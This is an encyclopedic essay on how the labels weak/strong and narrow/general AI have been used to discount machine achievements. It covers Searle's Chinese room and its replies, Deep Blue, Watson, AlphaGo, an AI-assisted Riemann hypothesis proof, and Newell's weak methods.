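# Strong and Weak, Narrow and General AI: How the Labels Were Used to Discount Achievements

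## The four labels and the charge against them

Philosophers, researchers and journalists use four labels to sort artificial intelligence systems into a lesser kind, called weak or narrow AI, and a greater kind, called strong AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). The labels arose at different times to answer different questions, though many writers treat them as two pairs of synonyms. They matter most when a machine does something people had thought required intelligence, because observers must then decide how much the success shows.

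On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge had worked on it for months with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 22 November the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He added that it did not mean AGI had arrived, and compared it with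 the victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov in 1997: "an absolutely amazing use of brute force in a special-purpose way".

An earlier verdict of this kind came in March 2016, after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Se-dol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. That week, Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* called the victory impressive but "a relatively narrow achievement". We can call this discounting. The writer accepts that the machine succeeded but denies that the success counts toward intelligence, or toward general AI.

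The charge against the labels is that the lesser one can always be applied. Whatever a machine succeeds at, an observer can call it a specialist in that, first in chess, then in board games, then in mathematics or in problems whose answers a computer can check. Part of this is true and harmless. Any finite list of achievements fits the description "good at exactly these things", so no single achievement proves that a machine is general. But the charge is also that people who apply the lesser label widen its description after each success and never say what would be enough, so that no success can count.

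The charge builds on an older observation called the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, called it an odd paradox, in which other disciplines absorb AI's successes and AI researchers keep only the unsolved problems. According to a saying known as Tesler's theorem, AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Chess is the standard example of the effect. It had served as a proxy for thinking, but it suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue's victory, as Deni Ellis Béchard recounts in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025). Béchard adopts the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's explanation that people downgrade the ability to mere mechanism to keep human beings distinct. That is a conjecture about motive, and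 the chess case fits a simpler explanation about as well, that people learned from Deep Blue that chess needed less intelligence than they had supposed. The AI effect also differs from discounting because it changes what people mean by intelligence, whereas Marcus never suggests that mathematics needs no intelligence. He denies only that this success bears on the arrival of AGI.

### Four labels, three questions

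The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He used "weak AI" for the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind, for instance to state and test psychological hypotheses more exactly. He used "strong AI" for the thesis, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and that its program explains human cognition. Later writers also used "strong AI" for a machine with human-level ability in all areas, whether or not it has a mind, and used "weak AI" as a synonym for narrow AI. "Narrow AI", a term in use by the 2000s, means a system that performs well in one specialised area. "Artificial general intelligence", under one of several competing definitions, means a system that can handle the wide range of intellectual tasks that people can. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell,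 Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 and Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001.

Writers disagree about whether the newest label, AGI, was itself a way of raising the bar. Béchard presents it that way, saying that once machines could win at chess, the standard became competence across many domains. The journalist George Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, instead describes AGI as the term adopted by a small group of researchers who wanted to build thinking machines when their colleagues thought the ambition mad. Both accounts can be right, because the researchers' name for a higher aim also gave everyone else a way to describe what existing systems were not.

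The four labels mix three questions: whether a system has a mind, how many kinds of task it can do (its breadth), and how well it does a given task, usually compared with people (its level). Searle's pair, strong and weak AI, concerns only the mind. "Narrow" describes breadth, and people who call AlphaGo narrow usually grant that its level is very high. Most definitions of AGI require both breadth and level. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) classified systems by breadth and level in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They left out consciousness because, they argued, scientists have no agreed method for detecting it and a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do.

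The labels are less distinct in ordinary use. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI mean superhuman intelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. A speaker who says "that is not AGI" may therefore mean that the machine lacks a mind, lacks breadth or falls short of some level of ability. If the speaker does not specify which, they can still raise the other two objections after one has been answered.

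Three cases show how far the questions come apart.

A pocket calculator performs at a superhuman level but has almost no breadth. According to a 2016 article in Scientific American, a computer can do 858 trillion multiplications of eight-digit numbers in the time the best human calculator needs for ten. A pocket calculator is far slower than that but still beats everyone. Nobody credits it with a mind, and Searle wrote that his adding machine, like his car, understands nothing at all. Oddly, Morris and colleagues put calculator software at the bottom level of their scale, "No AI", although they reserve the top level for systems that outperform every human, as a calculator does at arithmetic. One can defend this placement, but not on the basis of performance.

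Early language models, by contrast, could attempt nearly anything a user could put into words, but they did much of it badly. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the best of them reached the level of the median skilled adult at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but were at about the level of an unskilled person or slightly above at most others, including mathematics and factual accuracy. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued the same year that such models were already AGI because of their breadth. Morris and colleagues largely agreed with them about what the models could do, but replied that breadth must come with a measure of performance.

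The remaining case is an animal, such as a dog. Searle assumes that animals, like people, have intentionality, the property by which a mental state is about something. A dog wants its dinner and expects it from the kitchen. It has a mind but cannot do algebra, and no amount of training will get it to the lowest level of a scale of intellectual tasks that starts with an unskilled human being.

So neither breadth nor a high level of performance guarantees the other, and having a mind guarantees neither. Searle and his opponents dispute whether enough breadth at a high enough level would bring a mind with it, and these cases do not settle that question. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target level of performance. On this definition, breadth can only be measured at a chosen level, so raising the target makes an unchanged system narrower.

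### Insulated categories and three checks

A category is insulated when someone applies it so that no possible result would move a case out of it. The fault lies in how the word is used, not in the word itself. One person may call AlphaGo narrow because it plays only Go, and would withdraw the label if it learned to do much else. Another may have decided in advance that whatever a program does is narrow. A definition isn't faulty just because no experiment could refute it, since definitions are not hypotheses, as Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. But a definition of AGI should give conditions under which competent judges could tell whether a system satisfies it. He writes that no system can pass a definition that none could fail.

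That sentence also applies to people who apply the higher label. A company that announces AGI based on tasks it picked itself has protected its claim from failure. Aguilera Briones considers this the main weakness of definitions that require only better-than-human performance.

Three checks help to tell an open use of a label from an insulated one.

1. Did anyone say beforehand what would earn the higher label?
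2. Does the lesser label predict something that could fail?
3. Does the speaker apply the same standard to people?

A threshold for AGI needs to be set in advance, because one that people can change after seeing the results cannot settle whether AGI has arrived. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes the term as "a constantly moving goalpost". People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance. In a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it the one mathematical result that people had singled out over three decades as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He adds that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, lists Marcus among the commentators whom the announcement surprised. But a warning sign of danger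 is not a criterion for AGI, so Marcus broke no promise by withholding the label. In his post, he argues that if AGI had arrived, the proof would not have needed a human mathematician to guide the work. He does not say whether an unguided proof would have been enough, and his other objections would still apply to one: the written proof runs to 250,000 pages, it has yielded no new technique that he knows of, and it relies on tools that people made for mathematics alone.

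People may honestly revise a threshold when they find that a test measured less than they had believed, but the timing makes an honest revision hard to tell from the AI effect. Within weeks of the announcement, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) proposed in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof is something shareable and intelligible that gives human beings insight, a definition that the new proof does not meet. The definition may well be a good one, since mathematicians wanted understanding from proofs long before computers wrote any. Still, its first effect is to exclude a result that everyone already knew about. Aguilera Briones seems right that whoever revises a criterion in such cases should declare the revision and apply it only to future results.

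Marcus does rather better on prediction, because he gives a reason for expecting the success to stay within mathematics. Lean can check a mathematical argument mechanically, and its library holds over two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people translated into code. He argues that biology, business and robotics have no counterpart to either resource. He also notes that he forecast in 2024 that methods relying on formal verification would help mathematics more than other fields. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything whose results can be definitely tested, including the improvement of AI itself. Both think checkable answers made the proof possible, but they disagree about how much else has checkable answers or can be given them. The advantage of such forecasts is that evidence can count for or against them, which it could not do for the label "only narrow" with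 no forecast attached.

Morris and colleagues ask which people definitions of AGI as human-level performance refer to. The median adult, the well-educated adult, the expert in each field and humanity as a whole set four very different thresholds, and Aguilera Briones thinks "better than a human" is impossible to score until the speaker picks one. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then reporting what share of them the machine outperforms. Without such a baseline, the standard tends to rise beyond what any real person can do. Béchard remarks drily that after AGI became the goal, programs such as Deep Blue and AlphaGo also had to solve doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market, "because, of course, that's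 what it means to be human". He observes that human abilities are uneven too, and that machines look lopsided partly because people judge them against the human mix of abilities.

### What speaks for the labels

The labels "weak" and "narrow" still mean something. The 2016 Scientific American article gives a reason why success at a well-defined task should tell us little about generality, which is that the competitor streamlined for the task wins. A hoe digs up roots better than a hand axe, and a hand axe digs better than a bare hand, but with each improvement we lose something the hand could do. Similarly, a machine may beat the champion because its builders left out everything the task did not need.

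Observers are used to inferring general ability from a special achievement in people, because anyone who plays Go at championship level can also hold a conversation, find the way home and learn another game. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, warned against doing the same with machines. He told the journal *Nature*, in remarks reprinted in Gulf News' *Master of Go, but can it win elsewhere?* (2016), that people's minds race ahead from beating a world champion to being able to do anything. He added that the technique behind AlphaGo was not broadly applicable. Demis Hassabis, who led the company that built AlphaGo, also separated "narrow" systems like Deep Blue from general intelligence, as Robohub reported at the time, though his company expected the principles behind AlphaGo to find wider use. Marcus has a fair point about 1997, when many writers predicted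 that Deep Blue would change the world. Its method did not generalise to much else, so a reader who had labelled the machine "narrow" would have made a better forecast.

A chess program that cannot play draughts does lack an ability. A critic can name that ability in advance and test for it, and would say much the same of a grandmaster who could not learn the simpler game.

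## Searle's strong and weak AI, a distinction about minds

Searle's terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" concern whether a computer that gives all the right answers understands any of them. His complaint about chess programs is about understanding, not the range of games they can play, so he would not withdraw it if they learned draughts.

### The definitions of 1980

According to weak AI, as Searle defined it, the computer is valuable mainly as a tool for studying the mind. According to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". Searle broke this thesis into two claims:

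1. The programmed computer literally has cognitive states, such as understanding a story.
2. Its program thereby explains human cognition.

He had no objection to weak AI, at least in that paper, and he attacked both claims of strong AI.

Searle's terms name views about computers, not kinds of computer. Two psychologists could run the same program, one to test a theory of memory and the other in the belief that the machine remembers. The first would be working within weak AI and the second within strong AI. Weak AI also covers less than later users of the term suppose. A program that detects credit-card fraud is not weak AI in Searle's sense, however limited it may be, because it is not a tool for studying the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes weak AI as the view that computers only simulate thought and that their seeming understanding is not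 real. Searle does believe that their understanding is not real, but his definition of weak AI doesn't include this belief. Someone who uses computers to test psychological theories may have no view about whether the computers understand.

People often forget the second claim of strong AI, but a machine could satisfy the first without satisfying the second. If engineers built a computer that understood Chinese by steps no human brain takes, it would have a cognitive state, but its program would not explain how people understand Chinese. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, separated the claims in a similar way. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he argued that a program that understands is no more a theory of understanding than a man who understands is. He was unsure whether this complaint applied to Searle or only to some of the researchers Searle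 was criticising.

Correct answers are poor evidence for the second claim, because programs that work quite differently can give the same answers. To test the claim, a researcher would have to compare the program's steps and mistakes with those of people. Searle was more cautious about this claim than about the first. He allowed that a program might be part of the explanation of human understanding, and said only that nobody had given the slightest reason to think so.

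### The restaurant story and the Chinese room

Searle's example of strong AI was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who wrote a program that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. When people are asked whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, although the story leaves this out. If the man is instead very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, they say yes. Schank's program could give the same answers because it contained a "script", a representation of what people know about visits to restaurants.

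Schank's claim for the program was fairly modest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he explained in 1978 that by "understand" he meant that the program could build a linked causal chain representing what happened in the story. Searle added in a note that he was not attributing the claims of strong AI to Schank. He found the literal claim in the work of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote that computers understand in exactly the same sense as people do.

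To test that claim, Searle imagined doing the computer's work himself. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching Chinese symbols by shape. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. He does not know that the people outside call the batches of writing a script, a story and questions, or that they call what he returns answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he understands nothing of the stories. The computer has only what he has, a program and some symbols, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either.

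The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in two premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it comes to understand Chinese as a result.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle needs only one case because of the first premise. According to strong AI, running the right program is sufficient for understanding in any system, so a single system that runs the program without understanding is a counterexample.

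Searle later gave a more general version of the argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its 1990 form. Programs are formal, meaning they handle symbols by shape alone. Minds have contents, meaning their states are about something. Syntax, the rules for handling symbols, is not sufficient for semantics, the meaning of the symbols. Therefore programs are not sufficient for minds. The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise. Searle added that brains cause minds, and inferred that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's.

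Searle's argument does not rule out a thinking machine. He said that a machine could "obviously" think, since people are such machines. He thought that an artificial one might do it too, perhaps with a chemistry unlike ours. But he denied that anything could think solely because it runs the right program.

### Four replies and what critics made of Searle's answers

Searle presented the argument at several universities before he published it, and he answered the objections he met there. According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and it is the whole system that understands. Searle replied that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still know no Chinese. Searle added that if input, output and a program in between were enough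 for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

Critics reply that a man who memorises the rules would not himself be the one who understands Chinese. McCarthy compared him to a Mr Hyde who carries out in his head a process called Dr Jekyll. Hyde's ignorance of Chinese leaves open whether Jekyll knows it. The philosopher David Cole raised questions that Searle had not considered, such as "How tall are you?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The room's answers would not give Searle's height or opinions, so if anyone understands the conversation, it is someone other than Searle. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) estimated that a person would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of scratch notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He thought the understanding would lie in the changing pattern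 of symbols on those notes. These replies show that asking the man cannot settle whether anything in the room understands Chinese, though they do not prove that anything does.

Supporters of the robot reply proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Searle pointed out that this concedes that thinking is more than handling symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he does not know this and is still only following rules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that running a program is not enough. But he argued that although a little man in the robot's head may be the wrong sort of connection between symbols and the world, this does not show that every connection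 is wrong.

In the brain-simulator reply, a program copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle found this an odd proposal from believers in strong AI, since he thought their whole idea was that we can understand the mind without studying the brain. He replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the formal pattern of the firings and leave out whatever in the brain produces mental states. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland answered with an analogy. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, and might wrongly conclude that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves, when in fact the magnet is moving far too slowly to produce visible light. Our sense that water pipes could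 not understand Chinese may be just as unreliable.

Supporters of the other-minds reply say that behavior is our only evidence that other people understand, so if a computer behaves as well as they do, we must credit it with understanding too. Searle answered briefly that the issue is what he attributes to people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He added that the study of the mind takes for granted that minds exist and can be known, as physics does with physical objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy seems right to suggest that this answer may be too short. A visitor from another planet who spoke good English would not share our biology, and most of us would judge from the conversation whether it understood us.

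### Why no performance can support strong AI

In each of these exchanges, Searle assumes that the machine works perfectly, whether it is the original room or a version with a robot body or a simulated brain. A better machine therefore cannot refute his argument. He also never relied on a machine's failures. Schank's program could handle only a few questions about restaurants, but Searle did not argue from that limit.

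Searle once allowed that behaviour is evidence of mental states. Some of his critics combined the replies and imagined a robot with a simulated brain whose behaviour was indistinguishable from a person's. Searle agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that this robot had mental states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would give up the idea once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. We know this about every computer from the outset, so his exception doesn't apply to any of them.

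The journal that published Searle's paper also printed comments by 27 researchers, several of whom asked what could count as evidence of understanding if behaviour does not. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells one at a time with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. He wrote that, on Searle's view, you would probably go on speaking exactly as you do now, except that "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". Nobody listening could tell when this happened. Pylyshyn took that as a reason to doubt Searle's view, but Searle could take it as another case of behaviour without understanding, so the thought experiment does not settle the disagreement.

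The philosopher Ned Block objected that Searle's argument depends on our intuition that certain things do not think. He argued that intuitions sometimes give way to science, and that we may have to adjust our concept of understanding if some machines turn out to belong to the same natural kind as people. Evidence could then bear on whether a machine understands. If the best theory of human understanding also covered a machine, Block would have grounds to say that the machine understood, even if this conflicted with our intuition about the water pipes.

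Searle mocked McCarthy for writing that thermostats can have beliefs, and said that if this were true the mind would be everywhere. McCarthy replied that he would ascribe beliefs to a system only when that was the best way to express what we know about it. For example, a child who is told that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot knows what the furnace will do. Under this practical rule, we judge whether a system has a belief by whether it is useful to say so. Searle would call that a metaphor, like saying that an automatic door knows when to open.

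In *Scientific American* in January 1990, Searle wrote that because the symbols in the room have no meaning of their own, someone could just as well interpret them as chess moves or stock-market predictions, and that there was no limit to such interpretations. McCarthy thought Searle had inadvertently made an empirical claim, and argued in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990) that experience with codes contradicts it. A message in a simple substitution cipher, where each letter stands for another, generally has only one solution once it is longer than about 20 letters. Chinese would need a longer text, but McCarthy was sure that a few hundred characters would be enough. If someone reads the character for "dog" as "IBM", it must also mean "IBM" the next time, and the first sentence has already restricted what the other characters can mean, so the stock-market reading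 soon stops fitting the text. One could invent a language in which the reading worked, but the description of that language would be about as long as the text.

McCarthy seems to be right about the texts. If only one reading fits a long conversation, an observer who takes the room's symbols to be about hamburgers is not simply projecting that meaning onto them. Searle could still say that the symbols mean nothing to the room itself, but he would have to defend that without claiming that they could be read as meaning anything. McCarthy concluded that we have no better evidence that Searle knows English.

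In 2002, Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt responded to Searle's argument by distinguishing two theses. The first, which they conceded Searle had refuted, is that any program that passes a conversation test must understand. The second, which they called empirical strong AI, is that people can write a program that satisfies our ordinary criteria for understanding. They argued that the evidence for this second thesis was already overwhelming. Performance can support it, but Searle never disputed that a program could meet the criteria people use from outside the room. The thesis leaves out his question, which was whether such a program actually understands.

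### The Chess Room and the argument with Kurzweil

In April 1999, nineteen years after the original paper, Searle applied his argument to Deep Blue, the chess computer that had beaten world champion Garry Kasparov. He did this in The New York Review of Books, in a review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil expected computers to exceed human intelligence before long and people to move their minds onto better hardware within decades. Searle thought Kurzweil was treating Deep Blue's victory as evidence for this, and examined how the machine had won.

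Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second. It followed moves and countermoves to about twelve levels, and for some positions as far as forty moves ahead. It gave each final position a numerical score, based on about 8,000 factors according to IBM, and worked back to the move that led to the highest score. Kasparov was consciously studying a board and planning a strategy, and Searle wrote that nothing remotely like that happened inside Deep Blue.

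Searle then imagined a Chess Room. A man who does not know chess sits in a locked room, receives symbols that mean nothing to him, looks them up in a book, and passes out other symbols. The symbols stand for chess positions and moves, and if the book is good enough, he wins. The people outside wrongly conclude that he understands chess. Searle argued that if running the program does not make the man understand chess, it does not make any computer understand chess either.

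Searle used two arguments here, which depend on different facts. The Chess Room argument applies to any program, even one that chose its moves exactly as Kasparov did, so the 200 million positions are irrelevant to it. They do matter to the second claim of strong AI. A machine that wins by a search no human could carry out is unlikely to explain how humans play, and Searle judged Deep Blue to be about as relevant to human psychology as a pocket calculator is to how we do arithmetic. If we learn nothing about the mind from Deep Blue, then it is not even weak AI in the 1980 sense.

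In the review, Searle said he would assume that computers can and will do everything Kurzweil predicted, but wrote that "these successes are irrelevant" to the questions that concern us about human consciousness and cognition. He also distinguished two senses of "intelligence". The psychological sense requires a mental life, so he is more intelligent than his dog, while a chess computer is not a candidate for intelligence at all. In the other sense, we call a machine intelligent because it gets better results, and Searle thought it "perfectly legitimate" to say that the chess machine has more intelligence than Kasparov.

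Kurzweil had predicted that once a machine beat the chess champion, people would say that chess had never been important, which is the AI effect. Searle saw no reason for them to say so, because people made the game to fit human abilities and limits, and it is as hard for them as it ever was. But he went further than his argument allows when he compared Deep Blue to a steel robot that no human footballer could tackle, and called both irrelevant to human concerns. A machine without a mind can still matter a good deal to people, for instance if it does their jobs better than they do.

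Kurzweil replied in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in May 1999 alongside Searle's answer. He accused Searle of contradicting himself by supposing that a computer could answer questions in Chinese convincingly without understanding Chinese. If something really does not understand human language, Kurzweil wrote, "it will quickly be unmasked by a competent interlocutor". He argued that a program that could avoid this would have to be as complex as a human brain. The man in the room was only the central processing unit, he argued, and the understanding was spread over the whole program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. Kurzweil added that he understood English although none of his neurons did.

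Searle answered that once you know a computer works by shuffling symbols, "its behavior is no evidence at all for consciousness". This is a stronger claim than the one he made about the robot in 1980, although the result for computers is the same. He replied to the point about the processing unit that the man cannot get from the symbols to their meaning, and neither can the whole computer. Kurzweil had also said he meant "functionally equivalent" re-creations of the brain, a phrase Searle found ambiguous. A pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to a person in producing answers to sums, but it does not produce the conscious thoughts that go with working them out.

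Searle never directly answered Kurzweil's point about unmasking, though it deserved an answer. Kurzweil predicted that conversation would expose a system that lacked understanding, while Searle's thought experiment assumes that it might not. Searle could have replied that he was describing a possibility, which requires only that the rules could be good enough. Even so, Kurzweil's prediction is harder to refute than it looks. Someone would have to find a system that lacks understanding but that nobody can unmask, and if Kurzweil takes the failure to unmask a system as proof that it understands, he will never recognize such a case. Both men had decided how to interpret a flawless conversation before any machine could hold one.

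### Watson and the same four words

In February 2011 IBM's computer Watson beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, including Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, as Markoff (2011) reported in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*. Searle responded in the *Wall Street Journal* under the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'", in an article that the blogger Warthen quoted at length in *Just FYI*. He described the Chinese room again, with a database in place of the batches of writing, and concluded that "symbols are not meanings" and that Watson had no way to get from one to the other.

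By then Searle had used the argument on a program with knowledge of restaurants, a machine that searched chess positions and a system that answered quiz questions on almost any subject. He did not need to change a premise, because the argument applies to all programs alike. For the same reason, it tells us little about any one of them. It could not show which questions Watson would get wrong, or whether the system would be useful in a hospital. Schank came to hold an opinion of Watson similar to Searle's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said in 2015 that Watson "doesn't know what it is saying".

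Language models, the programs behind current chatbots, have made the question more pressing. The encyclopedia's entry observes that if such systems write better than essayists and diagnose better than doctors, it begins to sound like sour grapes to say that they understand nothing. It also reports that ChatGPT, asked in 2024 whether it understood English words, replied that it did, then soon agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Neither reply is strong evidence, since Searle had remarked in 1999 that he could program his computer to print "I am conscious", and a printed denial is no more informative. The entry's more serious worry is that if machines come to use language as well as people do in every context, nobody will be able to detect "real" understanding, and it will make no difference to what we use language for.

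### The many-mansions reply

One of the replies that Searle answered in 1980, which he called the many-mansions reply, is about the definition of strong AI. Some people at Berkeley had told him that his argument assumes AI is only about analogue and digital computers, which just happen to be the present state of technology. They said that if mental states depend on particular causal processes, engineers will one day build devices that have those processes, and that this will be artificial intelligence.

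Searle did not dispute the forecast, since he had no objection in principle to such a device, but he objected to the new definition of strong AI. Strong AI had been interesting, he wrote, because it was "a precise, well defined thesis" that mental processes are computational processes over formally defined elements. If the term now covers anything artificial that produces and explains cognition, he said, his objections no longer apply, because there is no "testable hypothesis" left.

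Here Searle, a sceptic about AI, is making the charge of insulation against AI's defenders. He was largely right. The people who gave this reply kept the name "strong AI" but gave up the claim about programs that he had attacked. Their remaining claim still has some content, because it may turn out that nobody can build a device of the required kind. But no failure of any program could count against it, since a defender can always say that the right technology has yet to arrive.

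Searle called the original thesis "testable," but it is hard to think of a test it could have passed. A perfect conversation, a robot that behaved like a person, or a simulation of every nerve cell would not have been enough, because he had granted all of these and found no understanding in them. His only test was to imagine himself running the program and ask whether he understood. If that argument works, it refutes strong AI, but no machine could ever confirm the thesis. By "testable" he can only have meant that an argument could show it to be false.

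Searle discounts machines' achievements in one respect, because he accepts that machines succeed and denies that their success counts toward intelligence in the psychological sense. But he does not move the threshold. He said in 1980 that a machine must have the same causal powers as a brain to produce mental states, and he held Deep Blue and Watson to that same condition. Performance cannot show that a machine has those powers, but other evidence could in principle. Searle compared asking whether other materials could produce a mind to asking whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. Scientists would first have to find out how the brain produces a mind, and then engineers could try to build a mechanism that does the same, as they did with the artificial heart.

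Nobody can yet apply the condition. Searle admitted in 1999 that we have very little idea how the brain causes consciousness, so he could not say which of its powers a machine would need. Yet he credited dogs with mental states because we cannot otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because they have eyes, noses and skin much like ours. This is a reasonable way to judge a dog, but we make the judgement from behaviour and resemblance, without knowing which causal powers matter, and he would not accept a similar judgement about a computer.

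### Lacking a mind and lacking an ability

Searle denied that computers have minds but did not dispute any claim about what they could do, so his distinction implies no limit on their abilities. If a program with no mind cured a disease or ran a company, that would not contradict him.

People nevertheless use Searle's word "weak" to make forecasts. They say that a system is only weak AI, so it will never write a good novel or run a laboratory, for example. This inference mixes two meanings of "weak". In Searle's sense, calling a system only weak AI means that it is a tool without a mind, which does not imply that it will be bad at anything. In the later sense, "weak" means "narrow", so the system does well in only one area. That describes its current ability and gives no reason to say "never". The speaker takes the idea of impossibility from Searle, who argued that no program could by itself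 produce a mind, and applies it to tasks, which are the subject of the later meaning.

The inference would be valid with a further premise, that X requires a mind. Searle rejected that premise for arithmetic, chess and conversation in Chinese. Kurzweil came close to accepting it for conversation, since he held that if a system had no understanding, its lack of understanding would soon show. Kurzweil's premise and Searle's conclusion that no program is enough for understanding together imply a forecast that no computer will ever converse convincingly just by running a program. Neither man believed this forecast, because each rejected the other's claim. Anyone who accepts both claims has to explain the language models that by 2022 were writing college essays and passing law and medical exams.

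Some claims that a system "will never X" are harder to classify, because the word used for X covers both a mental state and an ability. "It will never understand a joke" may mean that the system will never find anything funny, or that it will never be able to explain why a joke works. If Searle is right, running a program will never by itself make a system find a joke funny, though no audience could check whether it did. But he gave no reason to expect the system to explain jokes badly, which anyone could check.

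People make the same slip in the opposite direction when they argue that a machine does X and must therefore be strong AI. If "strong AI" means a machine with human-level ability in all areas, X is some evidence for it, and how much depends on what X is. If it means a machine with a mind, they must also assume that only something with a mind could do X, which is the assumption Searle designed the Chinese room to attack.

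## Narrow AI, its origin, meaning and hard cases

The label "narrow" is a claim about what a system can do, and people can check it without settling whether the system has a mind. Writers have used the phrase "narrow AI" since at least 2002. By then researchers had been arguing about the contrast between narrow and general systems under other names for more than thirty years.

### Weak methods and expert systems

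In 1969 Allen Newell, one of the pioneers Searle later attacked for saying that computers literally understand, published an article on ill-structured problems. He wanted to relate the generality of a problem-solving method to its power. Bennett and Dietterich, in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, explain generality as the breadth of problems to which a method applies, and power as its efficiency in solving them. Newell hoped to show that every AI method improves on a very simple one called generate and test, in which one part of a program proposes solutions and another checks them.

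Two ways to solve x + 3 = 8 show why generality and power conflict. One program generates whole numbers and tests each one in the equation. This is slow, but the same generator also works for x² − 7x + 10 = 0 if someone changes the test. Another program rearranges the first equation and generates only 5, which wastes no effort but can't search for solutions to other equations. Bennett and Dietterich describe this change as moving knowledge of the problem from the test into the generator, which makes the program more powerful but less flexible.

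Newell called the general methods "weak methods". They include hill climbing, in which a program keeps moving to a slightly better solution until it finds no improvement, and heuristic search, in which it uses rules of thumb to choose which possibilities to explore. Sacerdoti, who worked on automatic planning, thought such methods were quite general but insufficient in practice for problems of any real complexity. Laird and Newell nevertheless suggested in *A Universal Weak Method* that they may be the basic methods of every intelligent system. Newell's term can confuse readers of the older literature, because his weak methods are broad, while "weak AI" in current popular use is narrow.

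AI researchers were also the first to complain that their successes were too specialised. In a history of the field, Newell (1983) wrote that each of the major early programs showed that a machine could do a single well-defined, difficult task, such as playing chess or proving theorems. None could do the wide range of seemingly trivial things we call common sense. From the mid-1960s many researchers therefore turned to small puzzles, such as how a monkey might get bananas that are out of reach. These puzzles would have looked insignificant a few years earlier, but researchers now aimed to understand everyday reasoning.

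According to Newell, that movement had run its course by about 1975, around the time that expert systems, programs with a large store of knowledge about one subject, emerged. Some researchers announced that AI had changed its paradigm from search to knowledge. Newell doubted this because heuristic search kept appearing in the new programs, and where it didn't, the problems were extremely easy given the knowledge people had put in. A system could therefore be specialised in what it did and still rely on a general method, which makes it harder to say what "narrow" applies to.

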